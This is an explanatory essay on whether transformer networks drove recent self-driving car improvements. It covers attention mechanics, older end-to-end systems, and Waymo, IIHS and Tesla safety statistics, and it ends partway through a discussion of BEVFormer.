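# Did transformers cause the recent gains in self-driving cars?

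## How a self-driving system works and what a transformer is

A self-driving car uses software to read sensors such as cameras and control the steering, accelerator and brakes. University laboratories were testing such vehicles by the late 1980s, and interest grew after DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held contests for driverless vehicles in 2004, 2005 and 2007. Companies now run some self-driving cars as taxis with nobody at the wheel, and carmakers sell systems that a driver must supervise. The software relies heavily on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on large sets of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. The transformer is a neural network design that dates from 2017 and underlies large language models such as ChatGPT. Driving software improved sharply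 in the 2020s as the industry took up transformers, but the timing alone does not establish that transformers caused the improvement.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), whose terms are standard among engineers, sorts systems into levels by how the human and the machine divide the work. At Level 2, a kind of driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises it throughout, watching the road and handling whatever it misses. At Level 4, often called full autonomy, the system does all the driving within a defined area and set of conditions, and if something fails it brings the car to a safe state without human help. Because the levels describe this division of work rather than how well the system drives, a change of level is by itself poor evidence that the software has improved. Level 4 shuttles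 have run on enclosed airport tracks for decades, while a Level 2 system may face far harder streets.

### A left turn, stage by stage

For most of the field's history, developers wrote driving software as a modular pipeline, a chain of separately built stages that each pass on their results in a format chosen by engineers. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) counts about thirty modules in Stanley, the car that won DARPA's 2005 contest. *Autonomy 2.0* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) argues that most commercial systems inherited their software layout from the cars in DARPA's contests.

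An unprotected left turn, made across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, uses every part of the chain. *How transformer-based networks are improving self-driving software*, a 2024 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, uses an example of such a turn from researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google. Car A is about to turn left. Cars B and D are in its way, and what car C does will depend on A. Suppose also that a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb of the street A is about to enter.

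A self-driving system first senses its surroundings. A test car that Uber ran in Arizona in 2018 carried one lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software compared their readings with a detailed map to locate the car on its route. Perception then turns the raw readings into a list of objects, such as cars and pedestrians, each with a label, a position and a speed. Prediction forecasts where each object will be over the next several seconds. This is difficult because the forecasts depend on one another. For example, one car might go if another slows to let it through, and wait otherwise. If each of four cars has three plausible moves, there are 81 possible combinations of moves, and with ten cars there are 59,049.

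Planning chooses a path for A based on those forecasts. Older systems do this by searching for the best path that satisfies a set of hand-tuned rules. Control converts the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the same sequence and argues that it helps engineers because they can debug, improve or replace one module without rebuilding the others. If car A pulls out in front of B, engineers can check whether perception failed to detect B, prediction got B's motion wrong or planning allowed too small a gap.

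### What a labelled box leaves out

This arrangement loses information when one module passes its output to the next. The perception module commonly describes a pedestrian as a labeled three-dimensional box, defined by seven numbers: three for position, three for size and one for heading. The box leaves out details that a human driver waiting to turn would notice, such as whether the pedestrian is looking at a phone, pushing a stroller or glancing back at the traffic, and no later module can recover them. Tampuu and colleagues give the subtler example of a hidden car at night, whose headlights may reveal it by reflecting off other objects. A list of detected objects doesn't include such reflections.

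Mu, Ji and colleagues at Waymo measured the loss in *MoST* (2024). They started with a prediction model that received boxes, map data and traffic signals, and added learned descriptions of each part of the scene, computed from camera and lidar data. The average distance between the true path and the closest predicted path fell by 10.3%, and a second accuracy score improved by 6.6%, so the boxes had been leaving out useful information. The gain is modest, and it was measured on forecasts of recorded traffic, so it doesn't show that driving became safer. The new model also kept the boxes, which are compact and which engineers can rearrange to build imaginary scenes for testing.

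The Uber car shows how much worse a badly designed link between perception and prediction can be. In March 2018 it struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still more than 100 metres away. It classified her first as a vehicle and then as an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and then classified her as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the prediction software discarded her tracking history and started again, usually by treating her as stationary. It did not place her squarely in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

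The crash does not refute modular design. The operator was looking down, the system was designed to delay emergency braking for a second, and its designers had not planned for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber later changed the software so that an object kept its history when its label changed. This fix required neither a transformer nor a single large network, but engineers had to learn from a death that the interface should preserve that history.

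### Attention in a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers that stands for one unit of the input: a word, a patch of an image, a car, a stretch of lane. Its central operation, attention, lets every token draw information from every other token in proportion to a learned measure of relevance. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define it in one line:

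Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Three learned matrices convert each token into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. A token's query encodes what to look for in other tokens, its key is what their queries are compared with, and its value is the information it passes on. Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d is the length of each query and key. The product QKᵀ gives one score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results in that row.

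Take three tokens from the left turn, with invented vectors of length two. The query of car A is (2, 0).

| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A, turning | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | (1, 0) |
| Car B, oncoming | (2, 1) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.768 | (0, 4) |
| Pedestrian | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.187 | (2, 0) |

The new vector for car A is the weighted sum of the values, (0.42, 3.07), and most of it comes from car B. If B brakes to a halt and its key becomes (0, 1), B's score drops to zero and the pedestrian's weight rises from 0.19 to 0.67. This happens without retraining, because the model uses fixed learned matrices to compute the weights between tokens from the current scene.

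Dividing by √d keeps the typical size of the scores from growing with d. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so with d = 64 a typical undivided score is around 8. Softmax gives a token nearly 3,000 times (e⁸) the weight of one whose score is 8 lower, so without the division it would often put almost all the weight on one token, leaving very little training signal to correct it. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight attention operations side by side in each layer, followed them with a small network that processes every token separately, and stacked six of these layers to read the input. They also added position information to the tokens, since attention alone doesn't use their order.

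### Convolutional and recurrent networks

Two older designs make stronger assumptions about their input. A convolutional network slides the same small filters, often three or five pixels wide, across an image. It assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. These assumptions suit camera images and greatly reduce the number of weights needed. A recurrent network reads its input one element at a time and updates a running summary with each. It assumes that order matters and that a summary of fixed size can hold whatever will be needed later, so information from a hundred steps back has to survive a hundred updates. Attention makes none of these assumptions. Any token can affect any other in a single step, and the network must learn from training data the regularities that the older designs build in.

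This freedom requires a lot of computation when the input is long. For n tokens, each a vector of length d, Vaswani and colleagues give the computation in an attention layer as proportional to n²·d, compared with n·d² for a recurrent layer and k·n·d² for a convolutional layer with filters of width k. Doubling the number of tokens therefore doubles the computation in a recurrent or convolutional layer and quadruples it in an attention layer. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that the memory required by basic attention also grows with the square of the number of tokens. Three hundred tokens make 90,000 pairs, which is manageable, but turning 300,000 pixels and lidar points into one token each would make 90 billion. Mu and colleagues therefore compressed the whole scene into a few hundred tokens before the transformer received it, and other designers restrict attention to small windows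 of an image.

But when inputs are short enough that n is smaller than d, attention takes less computation than recurrence. It also processes all tokens at once, whereas a recurrent network must take n steps in order. Parallel processing suits the graphics processors on which developers train large networks. Cars still use older designs too. *Transformer-Based Autonomous Driving Models and Deployment-Oriented Compression* (Zhong, Shi and colleagues), a survey of models released up to 2025, reports that convolutional detectors remain competitive where efficiency matters.

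### Design, training, pretraining and scale

Andrew Chapin, chief operating officer of the self-driving company Nuro, told Understanding AI that techniques borrowed from large language models had made its vehicles smoother and more confident. Chapin had a reason to favor such techniques, since Nuro had recently cut almost half its staff and staked its future on them. The claim is also hard to test, because a driving company can borrow at least four things from language models. The first is the design of the network. The second is the training method. Developers can train each module separately, or they can train the system end to end, using errors in the final driving output to adjust every part together. The third is pretraining, in which the network learns from general material, such as web images, before it is trained on driving. The fourth is scale, meaning the amount of driving data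 and computing power. In public debate, people tend to call all of this "transformers" or "end-to-end AI".

End-to-end driving is much older than the transformer. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a network at Carnegie Mellon University that took in a coarse camera image and laser range readings and output a steering direction. The network had 29 units between input and output, and every unit was connected to all those in the next layer. After training on 1,200 simulated road images, it steered a van along a 400-metre wooded path at half a metre per second. Training took half an hour, whereas other groups at the university had spent months tuning conventional image processing to reach similar performance. Pomerleau also proposed a future extension with local connections that would reflect the two-dimensional nature of images, which is much of what a convolutional network provides.

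A year later, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported that ALVINN could learn in under five minutes from watching a human drive, and could reach 20 miles per hour. The earlier paper had attributed ALVINN's low speed to the slow computer in the van and predicted large gains from a faster one. Even for a network with only 29 hidden units, the two papers don't establish how much of the higher speed came from the new training method and how much from computing power.

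DAVE-2 came from NVIDIA, which makes the processors that such systems run on. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a convolutional network with about 250,000 weights to map the image from one front camera to a steering command, using data drawn from some 72 hours of human driving. Its early layers came to respond to the outlines of roads, although it was never explicitly trained to recognize lane markings. Bojarski and colleagues named ALVINN as an inspiration and attributed their own advance to 25 years of growth in data and computing power and to experience with convolutional networks, so design and scale had again changed together.

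| System | Network design | Training | Pretraining | Driving data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALVINN | Fully connected | End to end | None | 1,200 simulated images |
| DAVE-2 | Convolutional | End to end | None | Drawn from about 72 hours |
| MoST | Transformer | Scene descriptions and prediction together; boxes come from a separate system | Large image models | Waymo's public motion dataset |

A system can also use transformers without end-to-end training. Zhong and colleagues list transformers for object detection, tracking, lane detection, map building and trajectory prediction, and describe their use in planning. A developer could train a transformer for each task separately and connect them through conventional bounding boxes. Wu and colleagues propose a simpler system with two modules, perception and action, and a transformer in each. End-to-end training can also keep separate modules.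 *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes systems that have separate perception, prediction and planning modules and train them jointly.

Pretraining can also be varied on its own. Mu and colleagues tried several pretrained image models in the same driving system; one gave the best results, but others also brought considerable gains. Although the four can be varied separately, a change in one can lead to a change in another. A design that processes its input in parallel makes it cheaper to train on very large datasets, so a developer who adopts transformers may well use more data as a result. Some of the gains from scale would then be due indirectly to the design.

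### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Researchers test driving models in two ways, which can give conflicting results. Open-loop evaluation compares a model's proposed path or steering with what a human driver did in a recording. The model never controls the car, so even if it steers wrongly, the next frame still comes from a car that the human kept in its lane. In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions change the input it receives next.

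Suppose a model's steering would shift the car two centimetres to the right at every frame, ten frames a second. An open-loop test would show only a tiny error at each frame, but in a closed loop the car would be a metre off course after five seconds. Careful human drivers seldom end up in that position, so the training data may not include it. Tampuu and colleagues call this the distribution shift problem. Developers can reduce it by adding examples of recovery to the training data. Bojarski and colleagues did this with images they had artificially shifted and rotated, paired with steering that would bring the car back.

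Their simulator is a clear early example of a closed loop. It took recorded video, altered each frame to show the view from wherever the network had steered the virtual car, and gave the result to the network as its next input. Whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator reset it and counted an intervention. Bojarski and colleagues counted each intervention as six seconds of non-autonomous driving, so ten interventions in 600 seconds gave a score of 90% autonomy. On real roads in New Jersey, they reported about 98% for a typical drive. That figure excluded lane changes and turns from one road to another, so DAVE-2's record is not evidence of how it would handle the left turn described at the start of this account.

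### Necessary, sufficient or largest

Reviewers disagree about why end-to-end driving revived. Nebot and Berrio Perez attribute it to scale, above all to data from large fleets of cars. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) especially credits deep reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and reward. Wu and colleagues expect transformers to take over because they generalize well. These explanations may not conflict, since "transformers caused the gains" can mean at least three things.

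The claim that transformers caused the recent gains can mean that they were necessary, so that developers using only convolutional and recurrent networks would not have achieved the gains even with the same data, computing power, training methods, sensors and testing. A weaker version is that developers would have achieved them later or at greater expense. The claim can also mean that transformers were sufficient, so that adding them to a 2019 system and changing nothing else would have produced the improvement. Or it can mean that transformers contributed more than any other single change, which could be true even if they were neither necessary nor sufficient.

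On the last reading, a change's contribution can depend on the order in which the changes are made. Imagine a car that needs 100 human interventions over some distance. With transformers alone it needs 90, with more data alone 80, and with both 40. If the developer adds transformers first, they account for 10 of the 60 interventions avoided; if the developer adds them after the data, they account for 40. The two figures differ because each change makes the other more useful. When changes interact like this, a claim about which one contributed most has no definite meaning until someone specifies the starting system and the order of the changes, or a rule for averaging over the possible orders.

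## What has improved since 2020, and how it is measured

In 2020 Waymo opened a taxi service to the public in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. People who speak of gains since then may mean fewer crashes, the ability to handle more kinds of road and weather, smoother driving, or faster expansion to new cities. These gains need not share a cause. Better forecasts of oncoming traffic might prevent crashes at junctions, while a new permit might do more to speed up expansion. The evidence for them is also uneven. US regulators require companies to report crashes, but there is no agreed public measure of smoothness, so the only support for Chapin's claim of smoother driving at Nuro is the company's own account.

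### Miles, rides and cities

Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which for years was the only US operator to publish its rider-only miles, meaning miles driven with no human driver or safety operator in the car. Waymo had passed 15 million such miles by August 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, puts the total at about 50 million by the end of 2024. Waymo's safety pages give 170.7 million miles through December 2025, and its latest update, which adds Atlanta, gives 271.3 million through June 2026. In the four areas that both totals cover, the cars drove 92 million miles in the first half of 2026, more than half their total for all previous years.

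Waymo's rides grew as steeply, from 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The company announced about 150,000 a week in October 2024 and 500,000 in March 2026. The newest official count covers only California, where Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites the state's utilities commission for that figure and reports that it was 50% higher than in September 2025.

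Waymo has also begun entering cities faster. IIHS dates its first public services to 2020 in Phoenix, 2022 in San Francisco, 2023 in Los Angeles and 2024 in Austin, or about one a year. On 1 September 2026 it opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver, bringing its total to 13 metropolitan areas. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports that total and cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. In late October Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

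Ride counts depend on money, permits and demand as well as on driving skill. In July and August 2026, Waymo's California rides were about 9% below their June level, a dip Hubbard connects with a pause of more than two months in freeway driving. In mid-August the state approved a larger territory, and the area in Waymo's filing grew from five counties to 18, but the approval did not make the cars more capable.

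Total miles also exaggerate how fast Waymo's service is growing. In California, Waymo drove 18% more miles in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and 47.9% of the miles had no rider aboard. Total miles are still the right basis for a crash rate, since an empty car can hit someone.

### Three serious crashes against an expected 38

Waymo's best-known safety claim is that, through December 2025, its cars had 92% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo did the calculation itself and has a commercial interest in the result, but it publishes the crash identifiers and mileage so that others can repeat the work.

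Waymo identifies its own crashes from the reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires under a standing order. It then requests the police report on each crash with an alleged serious injury or death, and counts the crash if police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death to anyone involved, inside or outside the car. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and total mileage from the counties where Waymo operates, limited to passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, excluding freeways. Waymo weights each district by how much it drives there, because dense districts have more crashes. Both counts include crashes regardless of fault.

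At the human rate of 0.22 serious-injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 38 such crashes over 170.7 million miles. Waymo had three. With a count of three, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. If the human rate is taken as exact, the true reduction could therefore be anywhere from about 77% to 98%. By June 2026 the expected number had risen to about 58 and Waymo's count was still three, which gives a reduction of 95% and a range of roughly 85% to 99%.

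The numbers are firmer for more common crashes. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes with any reported injury, compared with about 1,024 expected from the benchmark, and about 80 in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, compared with about 437 expected. Both are reductions of 82%. At intersections, where the left turn in the previous section takes place, the cars had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected.

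Several features of the method affect how much these percentages mean:

- **Missing reports.** If a police report has not arrived by publication, Waymo marks the crash "unknown" for serious injury. With a count of three, even two or three late additions would matter.
- **Unreported human crashes.** Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags, which probably understates the human rate and so works against Waymo.
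- **The choice of benchmark.** Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles. The human benchmark runs from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so a city's percentage depends heavily on how well Waymo has estimated the human side.
- **The average driver.** The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo would prefer to add a comparison with sober drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

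The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that a crash can injure fewer people when nobody is in the robotaxi, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This suggests that empty cars don't explain most of the reduction, though they may explain some of it. The lack of freeway data is harder to answer, because freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes and the comparison excludes them. Waymo also reports no separate result for deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough to give one.

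Insurance claims offer a partly separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the driving population. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, so having newer vehicles explains little of the difference. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the comparison in collaboration with Waymo, which limits its independence.

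### An outside count

IIHS started with the raw federal reports for 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicates and incidents where the automation was off, then judged from each description whether an ordinary person would have reported the crash to the police. It kept 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million, according to Electrek, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

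This method depends on human judgement about which crashes people report. But Waymo would have needed about 203 such crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have had to dismiss well over a hundred by mistake. The results by city are less certain. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result is based on about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the overall human rate, there would be about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would greatly change the comparison.

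IIHS is not a wholly detached judge, since Waymo's website quotes the institute's chief research officer praising the company's openness in a section on research partners. But IIHS sorted the crashes itself and published the unflattering results for San Francisco and Austin.

Crash rates don't measure fault. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025 and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was caused by a wheel detaching, not by the driving software.

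### Tesla and the Chinese operators

Tesla needs separate treatment because it offers both supervised and unsupervised driving. Its customers can buy Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 driver-assistance system. Crash counts for those cars reflect a human and a computer working together, since the driver can correct a mistake before it causes a crash. The same is true of robotaxis with a safety monitor aboard. Only Tesla's miles without a human supervisor are comparable with Waymo's.

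Those miles are few but growing quickly. Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed one million unsupervised miles by 3 September 2026, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In its first robotaxi safety report, Tesla listed 608,130 miles without a monitor in Dallas between 22 January and 18 October, second only to Austin, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Waymo says its cars drive over four million miles a week, so Tesla's first million equals less than two days of Waymo's driving.

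A million miles is too few to establish that a self-driving car is safer than a human driver. At the human crash rates in Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would average 0.2 serious-injury crashes and 1.6 airbag crashes over that distance. They would have no airbag crashes about one time in five, so a self-driving fleet that had none would be only weak evidence of greater safety.

Vehicle registrations don't show how many cars are carrying passengers, as IT之家 notes. On 17 November 2026 Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles on the Texas register and Waymo had 1,321. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that by 26 November the register held 1,107 of Tesla's two-seat Cybercabs, but riders had logged sightings of only 518. Two months earlier, *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) had reported that just eight Tesla robotaxis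 were active in Austin over seven days. Sightings and activity trackers miss some cars, so the true number in service lies between those counts and the number registered.

The size of a service area can mislead in the same way. A company can declare a large zone long before it can pick people up promptly throughout it. Tesla enlarged its Houston zone in October 2026 with only 34 cars to cover it, a mismatch Lambert (2026) mocks in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*. Density also varies within Waymo's service, where Bloomberg's estimates imply more than twice as many cars per square kilometre in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

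The main operators in China are Baidu (through its Apollo Go service), Pony.ai and WeRide. Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, or about 240,000 a week, which is close to Waymo's weekly total that April. This makes it unlikely that the growth of driverless services depended on something unique to Waymo. However, ride counts don't measure crash rates, and they are a poor guide to which company's software drives better because fares, streets and permits differ.

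### Disengagements and remote assistance

Until a company removes the driver, it has no record of driving without one, so outsiders have often looked at disengagements, which occur when a test driver takes over or the software hands back control. California requires companies to report them, but the rates are hard to compare. If one company logs ten disengagements in 10,000 miles on downtown streets and another logs one in 10,000 miles in a quiet suburb, the second may have just chosen easier roads or told its drivers to intervene less readily. A company can also improve its rate by testing where its cars already do well.

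Federal crash reports have a similar weakness. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes using these reports to watch for incidents, which works well, from using them to compare companies, which requires knowing how far and where each one drove. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, and 10 for Amazon's Zoox, but it could not calculate crash rates without the companies' mileage. NHTSA also raised its threshold for reporting minor damage in 2025, so a fall in the raw count since then may reflect the new rule.

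Driverless cars still get human help. A Waymo vehicle in a confusing situation can request more information from a remote worker, and Waymo describes this assistance as part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. In the third quarter of 2026, its California cars made 161,824 stops for remote assistance, or about four for every 100 rides and 4.9 per 1,000 miles. Hubbard found the same rate per mile in the previous quarter.

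A stop for advice is much less serious than a crash, and the figure doesn't imply that someone is steering the car remotely. But if remote workers resolve situations that would otherwise strand a car, then some of the growth in rides is due to them and the procedures that support them, rather than to any neural network. Measuring that share would require the rate of assistance on similar streets in 2020 or 2021.

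### The argument that there was no leap

A sceptic could argue that nobody has shown a jump in ability, so there is no gain to attribute to transformers. Companies have released the numbers that suit them and withheld much of the rest, including longer-term records of human assistance. The number of rides and cities served may have grown because investors paid for thousands of cars and regulators allowed them on the road.

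Waymo's crash comparisons support this argument more than the headlines suggest. The earliest result below comes from a comparison by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises. The March 2026 figures come from Waymo (2026). Each row counts all miles driven up to its date, and a dash means the source doesn't give the figure.

| Rider-only miles | Any injury | Airbag deployed | Serious injury | Source |
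|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | −80% | – | – | *Where ADS Crashes Differ* |
| 56 million | – | – | −85% | eWeek |
| 96 million (June 2025) | −80% | −79% | – | Understanding AI |
| 170.7 million (December 2025) | −82% | −83% | −92% | Waymo |
| Over 220 million (March 2026) | −82% | −82% | −94% | Waymo |
| 271.3 million (June 2026) | −82% | −82% | −95% | Waymo |

Waymo changed parts of its method, so small differences mean little. But the injury reduction was already 80% when the cars had driven 7.1 million miles, and it has hardly changed since. Only the reduction in serious injuries has grown, and that figure depends on very few events. If the cars had kept crashing at their rate up to December 2025, the expected number of serious-injury crashes in the next 100 million miles would have been about 1.8, with a one-in-six chance of none.

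Subtracting one running total from the next can reveal recent changes that the totals hide. In the four areas with data at both dates, Waymo had about 0.71 injury crashes per million miles up to December 2025 and just under 0.6 in the six months after. Airbag crashes rose from 0.28 to about 0.32 per million miles. Chance could easily account for both changes. Across California, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that incidents per million autonomous miles fell between December 2020 and November 2024, but a trend that large would arise by chance about 27% of the time.

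Waymo's recent collision figures do point to a sharp improvement. The company reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, even though its cars drove further. The rate fell from about 10 per million miles to 6.0, the lowest in the seven quarters that the state has published in this form, and the drop is too large to be chance. These collisions include any contact, however minor. The cars also drove far more miles between rides, so some of the fall may come from where they went. The fall came years after the industry began to adopt transformers.

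Waymo's software may have improved even if its crash rate stayed flat. Waymo removes the human driver only after its own review finds a release safe enough, so all rider-only miles are driven by software that has passed. The company can then use improvements to drive on harder streets, in more cities and at busier hours instead of to reduce crashes. If the injury rate stays level while the driving gets more difficult, the software has improved. But Waymo's published figures don't measure how much harder the driving became. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars kept to urban roads Waymo had mapped in advance. None of the five areas in the safety comparison gets much snow. A winter of service in Denver, which does, will reveal more about the range of conditions the software can handle than another hundred million miles in Phoenix.

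Drawing on their years of safety work at the ride-hailing company Lyft, Yarin and Anand (2026) argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a passenger can be harmed without the car hitting anything. Crash rates also don't count the times a car blocks a street or drops someone off in a dangerous place. The public statistics therefore can't show how much the software has improved in these respects.

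The published crash record contains no clear leap, but Waymo's expansion still needs explaining. Waymo went from four metropolitan areas at the end of 2024 to 13 about 20 months later, and its injury rate did not rise in the areas with published results. It needed money and permits to expand, but those alone don't keep a car from hitting people in a new city. It is harder to tell whether a change of software made the difference, because Waymo pools the crashes of all its software and hardware releases in one total, so we can't use its figures to tell whether any new generation drove better than the last.

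## The view that transformers made the difference

No crash figures settle whether transformers made the difference, so the case for them rests on what engineers say about their own systems and on an explanation of what transformers can do that older designs could not. The most direct testimony comes from Dmitri Dolgov, who joined Google's self-driving project when it began in 2009 and is now co-chief executive of Waymo. He went through the history of the field in an August 2024 interview, *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024).

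Dolgov said that convolutional networks greatly improved perception from cameras, lidar and radar around 2012. Waymo then tried them on other parts of driving, with "some interesting but limited success". The transformer arrived in 2017 and, according to Dolgov, let the company take machine learning "to new areas well beyond perception". He named three: predicting what other road users will do, planning the car's own path, and generating realistic traffic in simulation.

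If Dolgov is right, older networks could already detect car B in the left turn, and the bottleneck was predicting whether B would give way. But he gives no figures in the interview, and "limited success" could mean anything from a failed experiment to a system that worked a little less well than Waymo had hoped. Dolgov also had a reason to tell the story this way, because he was speaking to George, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, which published the interview in a series called AI Revolution. Still, he knows about attempts that outsiders never saw, and there is a technical reason to expect convolutional networks to struggle with traffic.

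### Distant cars in a convolutional network

Engineers who use a convolutional network to predict traffic first draw the scene from above as an image. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) lists several such systems among earlier work on prediction. Suppose each pixel covers half a metre and car B is 60 metres, or 120 pixels, from car A. A filter three pixels wide moves information by one pixel per layer, so B would not affect the forecast for A until the 120th layer. Designers shorten the path by shrinking the image between layers, but each reduction makes positions less precise, and judging whether A has room to turn requires a fairly exact position for B. Attention connects the two cars in a single layer, however far apart they are.

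Dolgov drew the same contrast by comparing traffic with language. Objects move smoothly from one moment to the next, he said, much as neighbouring words fit together, but "the global context of the scene really matters".

The argument is stronger against convolutional networks than against graph neural networks, which Seff and colleagues also mention. Graph neural networks pass information along links between cars and pieces of road, so they can also connect A to B directly. A transformer amounts to a graph network that links every pair of elements and computes from the scene how much each link should count. It still has an advantage, because engineers don't have to decide in advance which cars might affect one another.

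### One map from several cameras

Tesla's engineers also used attention in perception, where Dolgov credits convolutional networks with the breakthrough. Tesla's cars have eight cameras, but the planning software needs a single map, seen from above, with kerbs, lanes and vehicles at their true distances. *Tesla AI day 2021* is a transcript of a company event that Elon Musk said was meant to attract engineers. In it, Andrej Karpathy, who led the vision team, explains how the team produced this map from the camera images.

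About four years earlier, Karpathy said, the cars mostly kept to one lane on the highway, and a convolutional network could analyse each image separately. This stopped working when Tesla began to develop Smart Summon, a feature that drives a car through a car park to its owner. Engineers wrote a conventional program to project the kerbs from each image onto the ground and stitch them together, but found it extremely hard to tune.

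An object detected correctly in an image can still be put in the wrong place on the map. Suppose a camera 1.4 metres above the road detects a kerb, and the line of sight would meet a flat road 30 metres ahead. If the road climbs by one degree, the same line meets it after about 22 metres. A fixed formula that assumes a flat road when moving pixels onto the map puts the kerb eight metres too far away. The formula also can't account for a lorry that hides the kerb from the camera that would normally see it. A large vehicle can also stretch across five of the eight cameras, so that no single image contains all of it.

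Tesla used attention to weight the image features that inform each part of the map. The network starts with an empty grid and turns the position of each cell into a query. Features from all eight images supply the keys and values. The network can fill in a cell for the patch of road beside car A's front wheel mostly from the left camera in one scene and mostly from the front camera in another, because attention computes the weights from the images. Karpathy said that a single transformer block could do a lot of this work, and called the difference in results "night and day".

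Tesla had changed several things at once, however. The new network made its predictions on the map rather than in each image, learned from new labels in map coordinates, and combined the cameras before predicting anything. Tesla also began to warp every image to match a standard virtual camera, since each car's cameras point in slightly different directions, and Karpathy said this step alone improved performance "quite a bit". Much of the rest of the system used older designs. Convolutional networks still processed the images. The team tried three-dimensional convolutions, transformers and recurrent networks for combining information over time, and Karpathy presented a recurrent network as a favourite.

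### BEVFormer's 40,000 queries

Tesla showed pictures of its results but published few numbers. In *BEVFormer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) described a similar design in enough detail to follow. They were researchers at two universities and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and were not selling cars. Their map is a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each about half a metre wide, with the car at the centre. Each cell has a learned query.

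To fill in one cell, the network places four points above it at different heights, since the cell might contain a kerb or the roof of a van. It then uses the known positions and angles of six cameras to calculate where those points would appear in each image. Attention samples the image features at a few places around each calculated point and adds them up with learned weights. The network also learns how far from the calculated point to sample, so it can correct for a sloping road.

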